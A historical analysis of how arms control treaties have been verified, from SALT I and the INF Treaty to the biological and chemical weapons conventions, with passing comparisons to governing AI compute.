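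Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state will keep the bargain if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is what the state gains from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. S is the total benefit of the agreement to both sides, which is the most that anyone could offer the state for complying. The left side is therefore the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect from cheating.

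Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. A state does not gain by cheating if the chance of detection is at least 39 per cent. If the state can arm twice as fast (λ is 0.2), the chance of detection has to be about 94 per cent, so weapons that can be built quickly need much closer inspection.

Inspection can also reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or to build weapons aimed at the weaknesses it has found. That state then cannot credibly promise to keep the agreement, and the other state will refuse to admit its inspectors. In the example, if inspections became too revealing above 60 per cent effectiveness, the two states could limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

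Coe and Vaynman test this argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would expose what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to stop relying on British protection. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid weapons and protected him. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while helping his domestic enemies. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. In the Cold War, the CIA warned as early as 1951 that more thorough inspection would make Soviet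 concealment harder but expose more American secrets.

Other scholars give more weight to what governments want from an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought military advantage as well as stability when it negotiated limits on missile defences in 1972. On this view, talks often fail because each side wants to limit the weapons in which the other is ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, at less expense than an arms race. But that works only if both sides expect the same outcome from an arms race, and rivals often do not. Others blame domestic opponents of arms control for failed talks. Coe and Vaynman answer that these opponents have influence mainly because the proposed inspections are too weak to satisfy them. As the Iraqi case showed, it is also hard for outsiders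 to tell whether a government that complains of espionage is protecting legitimate secrets or hiding a violation.

### Counting from space

Satellites let the superpowers avoid the problem for a time. In May 1972 they signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately hide anything from them.

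The limits depended on what each country could check. Satellites could count missile silos, which take many months to dig, but could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. The interim agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries fitted more warheads to each missile.

Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a similar freeze that Washington proposed in 1964 and Moscow rejected. They credit the later success to better satellites. But the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse in 1964, because it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had caught up, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change was due to the satellites.

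Satellite pictures still needed explaining, so the ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides met in private, usually twice a year. American officials asked about what looked like extra missile silos. The Soviet side said they were protected control centres, and later evidence confirmed this. Soviet officials complained about shelters that the US Air Force had put over silos during building work, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. In 1976 Moscow admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers and agreed to hold back new missile submarines until it had finished. The commission cleared up misunderstandings and minor breaches well, but it had no power to decide a serious dispute.

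### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar further inland could help guide a missile defence of the surrounding region. In 1983 American satellites detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed.

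Although the building was easy to find, its purpose was harder to prove because the two kinds of radar can look alike until they operate. The Standing Consultative Commission did not resolve the matter. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later his administration called it a violation without qualification. Moscow argued that American radars in Greenland and Britain were unlawful. In September 1987 it let a US congressional group tour the unfinished station with cameras, and it stopped construction the next month.

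Washington stayed in the ABM Treaty but made clear it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it had violated the ABM Treaty. Later Soviet accounts attribute the choice of site to cost, because a lawful site further north would have required building on permafrost.

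The threat to withhold a treaty that Moscow wanted probably helped, but so did the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev, who had not approved the radar and had less reason to defend it. The six-year delay did little harm because the radar never went into operation.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the medium-range missiles that both sides deployed in Europe from the late 1970s, because these were small and travelled on trucks that could move at night. In talks on a treaty covering these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Moscow refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American plants, including those working on stealth aircraft. Coe and Vaynman report that the officials decided they could not accept their own proposal.

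The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspection rules were narrower than the United States had first demanded. Inspectors could visit listed bases at short notice and watch missiles being destroyed, 2,692 in all. Each side could also keep up to 30 resident inspectors outside one factory. The American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where the Soviet Union built a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Scanning equipment at the gate let them rule out an SS-20 in a container without learning the permitted missile's technical details.

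The Soviet attitude had also changed. In 1986 Moscow allowed private American scientists to place seismometers near its main test site. According to the memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman cite, the leadership decided that the generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. Coe and Vaynman take this to mean that the leadership now saw inspection as less harmful. It could equally count against their argument, because different people were judging the value of nearly the same secrets. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives politics more weight, arguing that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

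The two countries then extended inspection to their long-range weapons, in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START.

| Agreement | In force | Main limits | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Remote sensors, data exchange, and inspections until 2001 |
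| START | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules | Remote sensors, data exchange, missile-test data, inspections and resident inspectors |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads | Remote sensors, data exchange and up to 18 inspections a year, with none after March 2020 |

Under New START, each side gave the other a full set of data twice a year and reported changes in between. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and covered the contents so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. This count was more exact than START's, which had mostly assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of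 missile. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* credits decades of experience with inspections for the two sides' willingness to accept such procedures. But New START ended the resident inspections at Votkinsk and required the two sides to exchange much less missile-test data than START had.

Baker found no known major verification failures under the INF Treaty, START or New START, and reports that the verification systems detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Baker also notes that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. Each treaty gave their officials practice in protecting secrets during inspections.

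### How the limits ended

The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States detected what it judged to be a Russian violation. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its text provided. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and it later concluded that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a 9M729 container and claimed that the missile's range was just under 500 km, but a stationary display could not prove that. The United States left the treaty that August. China gave it a separate reason to leave, since China was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to both parties.

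New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchange but promised to stay within the numerical limits. President Vladimir Putin complained in the speech announcing the suspension that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases after helping Ukraine to attack them. This was the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, whether or not it was Putin's main motive. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw but had no clause on suspension, and Washington called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own data in response, which it described as a lawful countermeasure. Each side then had to rely on its satellites, which could count silos but not the warheads inside the missiles.

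New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the parties had used the single five-year extension it allowed. Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement, but President Donald Trump turned this down, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a new era of arms control that included China. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months during talks. When the six months were up, a source in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said there was no dialogue at all and saw no point in further Russian proposals.

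### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a short joint declaration, which each government could publish with its own country's name first. Xinhua published the Chinese version as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House published the American one as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

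Only the last of the declaration's four points concerns nuclear weapons. The others deal with UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the nuclear point, the leaders repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and undertook to hold talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) observed in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the text gives no date for the talks. It also sets no limit on any weapon, creates no inspections or exchange of data, and does not mention a successor to New START. It has no clauses on ratification or entry into force, so it is a political declaration, not a treaty.

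Reagan and Gorbachev declared at their 1985 meeting that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The five have also held regular nuclear discussions since about 2010, but the Arms Control Association judges that these have produced nothing tangible on disarmament.

China's participation may be more significant than the wording. Beijing had long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts, and it dropped its last arms control talks with Washington after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat the demand for cuts first, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but this is weak evidence of a change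 in policy. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when the Chinese were asked to stop their build-up, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons.

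## Biological and chemical weapons, with and without inspectors, 1972 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspection for almost three decades before either let the other's inspectors into a missile base. During that dispute, in April 1972, they and Britain opened for signature the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. Twenty years later, governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created its own inspectorate. The two treaties cover similar weapons and have mostly the same members, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspectors add.

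### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975. Under Article I, states may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread such germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of organisms, a vaccine maker may grow anthrax, but a virus unknown in 1972 is banned if somebody makes it as a weapon.

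This flexibility makes a breach harder to prove. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent looks suspicious in a country with no reactor that needs it, but a flask of anthrax may belong to a vaccine programme. An investigator has to find out how much more anthrax the laboratory has, how it processes it and why.

Governments accepted a treaty without inspectors partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Few officials also believed inspectors could verify such a ban.

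A party that suspects another of a violation has two formal options. Article V lets it consult the other state directly or ask for a meeting of all the parties. Article VI lets it complain to the UN Security Council, which may order an investigation unless a permanent member vetoes it. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not to investigate a suspected secret factory.

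In 1986 the parties added an annual exchange of information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Participation has been patchy. In the latest round described in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 states submitted reports, and 74 of them did not make theirs public.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

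The Soviet Union broke the convention from the start. At about the time it ratified, its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed weapons while openly making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military institutes employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the treaty gave the United States no way to show them this.

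An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was possible because anthrax occurred in local livestock and people can catch it by eating infected meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had questioned Soviet doctors about the outbreak, called the official account plausible in 1988. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

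Better evidence came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. They and their American colleagues reported in 1993 that the 42 victims they studied had severe bleeding in the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Inhaled spores cause this pattern, whereas eating infected meat mainly damages the throat or gut.

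Meselson then went to the city with a team that interviewed survivors and the families of the dead. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where each victim had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line, in villages up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

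President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted, in May 1992, that the military was responsible. That admission took 13 years and a change of government, and the scientific proof needed witnesses who were free to talk.

The first detailed account of the wider Soviet programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, takes the case as evidence that the lack of verification undermined the BWC. That is probably right, but inspectors might also have missed the programme. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly and missed its secret enrichment work. Regular visits would at least have obliged Moscow to explain why its civilian institutes needed such large fermenters and rooms for testing aerosols.

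### Why the trilateral visits failed

The British and American governments used Pasechnik's information to confront Mikhail Gorbachev in private. A joint team toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a wider scheme under which each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were supposed to follow once the three had agreed on rules.

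British and American teams visited Russian plants in late 1993 and early 1994. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, described the arrangement's breakdown in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The visitors thought the sites were former weapons plants, their hosts denied it, and there was no neutral body to judge between them. Russia in turn chose to visit factories belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, one of them on the site of a wartime germ weapons plant, and suggested that they too had a military purpose. The experience helped turn the American drug industry against international inspection.

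The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Russia has not opened its main military biological institutes to foreign inspectors since, and the US government still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme.

### The draft protocol and its rejection

Meanwhile, the BWC's members were trying to add verification to the treaty. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts called VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to continuous monitoring by instruments inside a plant. They found that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but some combinations, such as declarations followed by visits, could provide useful evidence. In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a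 complete compromise text of about 210 pages.

Under Tóth's draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine factories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have sent small teams to a random selection of these sites. It would have given two weeks' notice of each visit, which would have lasted about two days, and the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. The organisation could have followed up an unclear declaration with questions and, if necessary, another visit. It could also have investigated a suspected weapons facility if a majority of its council approved. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is easier to start, because it goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

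On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no rewording would fix it. He argued that it would do little to deter cheating or make it easier to detect, and that it would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk.

The first objection had some merit. Suppose states declare 1,000 sites, one of them hides a weapons programme, and inspectors make 50 random visits a year. They have a 5 per cent chance of visiting that site in any one year and about a 40 per cent chance over ten years. If a short visit on the host's terms has a one in five chance of finding anything suspicious, the chance of detection over ten years drops to about 10 per cent. These visits could not detect a programme in an undeclared building.

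The protocol's supporters replied that random visits were meant to keep states honest in their declarations, not to catch a weapons programme by themselves. Investigations would deal with suspicions about undeclared sites. A state that cheated would also have to hide the work from its own declared institutes or keep lying to foreign experts year after year. The European Union's members thought the visits were worth having even if they fell well short of proof.

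In response to concerns about commercial secrets, supporters noted that inspectors had worked in the chemical industry since 1997 without serious leaks, and that the host would control access. Drug companies reasonably replied that a biotechnology plant's most valuable asset may be a production strain, which a visitor could in principle steal with a swab, while a chemical company's secrets are harder to carry away.

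The American objections also conflicted with each other, because every limit on access that protected secrets made the visits less likely to detect anything. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a molecular biologist who followed the talks for the Federation of American Scientists, complained in *Allergic Reaction* (2001) that American negotiators had helped to weaken the measures that Washington then dismissed as weak. A less cynical reading, based on Coe and Vaynman's model, is that no level of inspection could have revealed enough to be useful without exposing too much to be safe. It is hard to tell which reading is right, since a government that simply disliked the treaty would have made the same two objections.

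Biodefence was probably the most sensitive issue. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could grow bacteria, and had planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials said the projects were defensive and therefore lawful, but a foreign inspector would have had trouble telling them from the early stages of a weapons programme. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year. From 2003 the parties held annual meetings on narrower subjects such as laboratory security, with no mandate to negotiate.

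### Russia's complaint and the AI proposal

The Biological Weapons Convention's own procedures have settled very little. In 1997 Cuba called the first formal meeting under Article V, alleging that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects on the island. The parties could not agree on what had happened.

Russia used both procedures in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work with American money. The United States and Ukraine said that they were public health laboratories, and UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme there. An Article V meeting in September ended without agreement, and Russia then made the treaty's first Article VI complaint. In November it asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain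 and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

According to the Arms Control Association (2024), Russia's accusations were among the events that led the parties to take up verification again. In December 2022 they created a consensus-based working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally binding measures".

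On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to enforce the BWC, using a new AI verification system "that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats because the United States had opposed verification talks for two decades. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the parties to focus less on the proposal's details and more on the political opening.

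Little has come of the idea so far. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an analyst with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, reports that the United States submitted no paper on it to the working group that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention verification until his final paragraph, and did not connect it with AI.

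Georgetown Security Studies Review sets out a more practical version. Software could compare a country's reports with its scientific papers, patents and purchases, and flag sudden changes, such as a busy laboratory that stops publishing. Analysts would then decide whether to ask questions under Article V. But if the software relied on public reports, it would miss countries that keep their reports confidential, and analysts would end up questioning the open countries most.

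False alarms would be a problem even with perfect data. Suppose the software screens 10,000 laboratories, five of which are making weapons. If it flags 90 per cent of those five and 2 per cent of the rest, it will produce about 200 false alarms and four or five real ones. An inspectorate could visit the flagged sites to identify the real cases, but the BWC has no inspectorate, and better software would not give anyone the right to enter the sites.

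CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the working group had provisionally agreed on about 90 per cent of its draft report by August 2026. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the text in recent sessions, and Russia had blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting in December 2025. The American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists trade as another dispute. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others, including members of an informal exporters' group, want to keep their right to refuse sales.

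The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Delegates were still discussing a new body to review scientific advances and "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The draft proposes another working group to develop verification measures, so even if the parties fully agreed, they would have to negotiate further before the BWC had any inspectors. The parties hold a review conference in 2027, and the next is due in 2032.

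### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling bombs. To guide inspections, the drafters added three lists, called schedules, which sort chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. The ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not on these lists.

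| Category | Examples | Ordinary uses | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Almost none outside research and medicine | No more than 1 tonne in the whole country; strict declaration and inspection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks, dyes and other modest uses | Declare from 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspection from ten times that amount |
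| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other large industries | Declare above 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Most of the chemical industry | Declare larger plants; inspection of some of them |

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, made about 240 industry inspections a year, among roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection. A team typically spends a day at an ordinary plant and up to four days at one that handles Schedule 2 chemicals. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with the site's declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. An average site is inspected about once in 20 years, although inspectors visit the riskier sites far more often.

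Companies accepted this partly because they had helped to design it. The main American chemical industry association advised the negotiators, hosted trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The inspectors' methods also limit what they can learn. They can set a portable chemical analyser to recognise only substances relevant to the treaty, so it can detect sarin but not identify a company's new pesticide.

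The parties have also destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, about 72,000 tonnes in all, with inspectors watching throughout. The United States eliminated the last of them in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. No comparable record exists for the Soviet biological stockpile, because Moscow never declared it.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections were meant for sites that a state had not declared. Their rules are a compromise between surprise and secrecy. After the team lands, the host has up to 36 hours to bring it to the site's outer boundary, where the two sides negotiate how close it may go. Meanwhile, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their landing, and they then have up to 84 hours to inspect.

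Inside the site, managed access rules let the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. The host can limit a chemical test to a yes or no answer about listed substances. In a building with many secret rooms, it can let the inspectors pick a few at random. If it closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the team's question another way. Inspection works best when the suspected item is large or leaves lasting traces. In four and a half days, a host could move documents or disinfect a small laboratory, but it would find it much harder to dismantle a nerve gas plant and remove every residue.

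No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. One reason is that an accuser risks its reputation if inspectors find nothing, since the suspect can then claim to be innocent, even if it moved the evidence first. The accuser may also have to reveal its sources, and it may face an inspection in return. Governments have usually preferred to ask questions privately. Wasil and colleagues count these inspections among the OPCW's powers, but after three decades without use they deter less each year, because governments learn to expect that nobody will request one.

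The United States weakened the procedure further in 1998. Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The treaty does not allow such a refusal. Other governments can cite the American law to justify keeping inspectors out.

The use of Novichok nerve agents gave governments an obvious reason to request a challenge inspection. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and in August 2020 a related agent nearly killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Siberia. OPCW laboratories confirmed the agent in both cases. The general ban already covered these agents in 2018, but they were not on the schedules until the parties added them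 in 2019. Britain publicly blamed the Russian state for the Salisbury poisoning, and 45 countries later put formal questions to Moscow about Navalny. None of them requested an inspection, which by then would have required knowing which Russian building to search.

### Syria under inspection

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, three weeks after sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) describes Syria's accession as a way to avoid them. The United States and Russia agreed on a much faster timetable than the treaty's, and the Security Council made it binding.

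Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and had shipped them abroad by June 2014, during a civil war. They were destroyed at foreign plants and on an American ship. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). No other OPCW member has given up an arsenal so quickly, and doing so greatly reduced what Bashar al-Assad's government could do with chemical weapons.

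The declaration was incomplete, however. From 2014 the inspectors raised 26 issues with Syria, such as traces of chemicals that it had not declared, and only seven had been settled by May 2026. Government forces also kept using gas. They dropped chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because so many industries need it, and they still had some sarin. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed about 90 people.

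Investigators from the UN and the OPCW traced that attack partly through samples from Syria's earlier disarmament. The sarin from Khan Shaykhun contained unusual impurities, and laboratories found the same chemical signature in samples of an ingredient that Syria had handed over in 2014. Together with evidence about aircraft and the crater, this pointed to the Syrian air force. Syria and Russia rejected the conclusion. Still, chemists would not have had samples to compare with the sarin if Syria had stayed outside the treaty.

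The American air strikes of April 2017, and those by the United States, Britain and France a year later, punished Syria more severely than the OPCW could. Syria's loss of voting rights in 2021 was "largely symbolic", according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Even after inspectors had lost confidence in Syria's declaration, no government requested a challenge inspection. Their reluctance is understandable, because parts of the country were too dangerous to visit and a search that found nothing would have helped Assad.

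Since Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors have been able to examine evidence they had missed. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 suspected sites and received over 7,500 pages of documents in a single delivery. Buried barrels had rotted but still contained traces of a chemical warfare agent. But the OPCW reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the new Syrian government opened an investigation.

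Abdulghany reports that Syria corrected its original declaration in June 2026 and that the OPCW expects to need a further 12.3 million euros for the work in 2027. Two months after the correction, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs they had found in May. Syria's state news agency reported this (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*), and Al-Monitor confirmed it (*Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The bombs were the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. In early November a team found more equipment that Assad's government may have used to make or deliver chemical weapons.

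*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes controls for AI computing similar to the OPCW's system, which it credits with making secret chemical programmes hard to maintain and providing clear consequences for violators. Syria is strong evidence against both claims. Assad's government kept part of its arsenal through 11 years of inspections, and the main penalty the OPCW imposed was the loss of a vote. The inspectors did establish early on that Syria's declaration was false, though they could not find what was missing.

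### Technology or politics?

Inspectors do have a harder job with biological weapons than with chemical ones. A state that wants a militarily useful stock of nerve gas needs tonnes of ingredients, many of them with few other uses, and production leaves residues that chemists can find years later. A bacterial weapon can start from almost nothing, because a single microbe that divides every 40 minutes could in theory produce about 69 billion descendants in a day (2³⁶). Counting material in and out, as the IAEA does with plutonium, therefore proves little. A laboratory can destroy its stock with heat or bleach and grow another from a hidden vial.

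But the technology does not rule out inspection. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq, who had far wider powers than any treaty grants, could not count the bacteria themselves, so they tracked the nutrients used to grow them. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, of which its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction. Iraq could not account for the rest, and in July 1995 it admitted to having had a biological weapons programme.

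Ricin offers a more direct comparison, because both treaties cover it. Under the chemical convention, a state must declare any facility that makes ricin in more than tiny amounts and open it to inspectors. The biological convention gives nobody a right to inspect. This difference comes entirely from the treaties. Ricin shows that some biological weapons can be inspected by ordinary means, but because it cannot reproduce, it does not show that the chemical system would work for anthrax.

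Politics explains much of the remaining difference between the two treaties. The chemical negotiators finished in 1992, when Russia and the United States were cooperating and both wanted to get rid of ageing stockpiles. The American chemical industry supported the treaty. The biological protocol was not ready until 2001, when a new American administration distrusted such agreements, the drug industry was opposed and biodefence spending was about to rise sharply. An inspectorate for biology would have been weaker than the OPCW in any case, but these circumstances do more than microbiology to explain why none exists.

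The lack of inspectors has not led to a rush for germ weapons. CBW Events points out that they never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the BWC much of the credit. The weapons' military drawbacks may also have contributed, since an infectious agent can spread to the attacker's own side and the disease takes days to appear.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* borrows heavily from the chemical weapons regime, with declarations, audits of large data centres and challenge inspections. A data centre resembles a chemical plant in being large, expensive and hard to move, but a trained AI model is more like a bacterium, because anyone with a stolen copy can make another at almost no cost. An inspector could count every chip in a data centre and still not know where the copies are.

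## Controlling supply and trade, 1974 to 2026

Governments can also slow the spread of a dangerous technology by refusing to sell it. A country that cannot buy a centrifuge or an advanced computer chip has to build its own, which takes longer and costs more. Refusing to sell does not require inspectors inside the buyer's territory, but nearly all sellers have to refuse, because the buyer needs only one willing supplier.

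### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) records that Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

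Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards would cover the material. A committee of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, had drawn up a "trigger list" of goods whose sale triggers this requirement. But the list left out technology such as plant designs, and France, a major exporter, had joined neither the committee nor the treaty.

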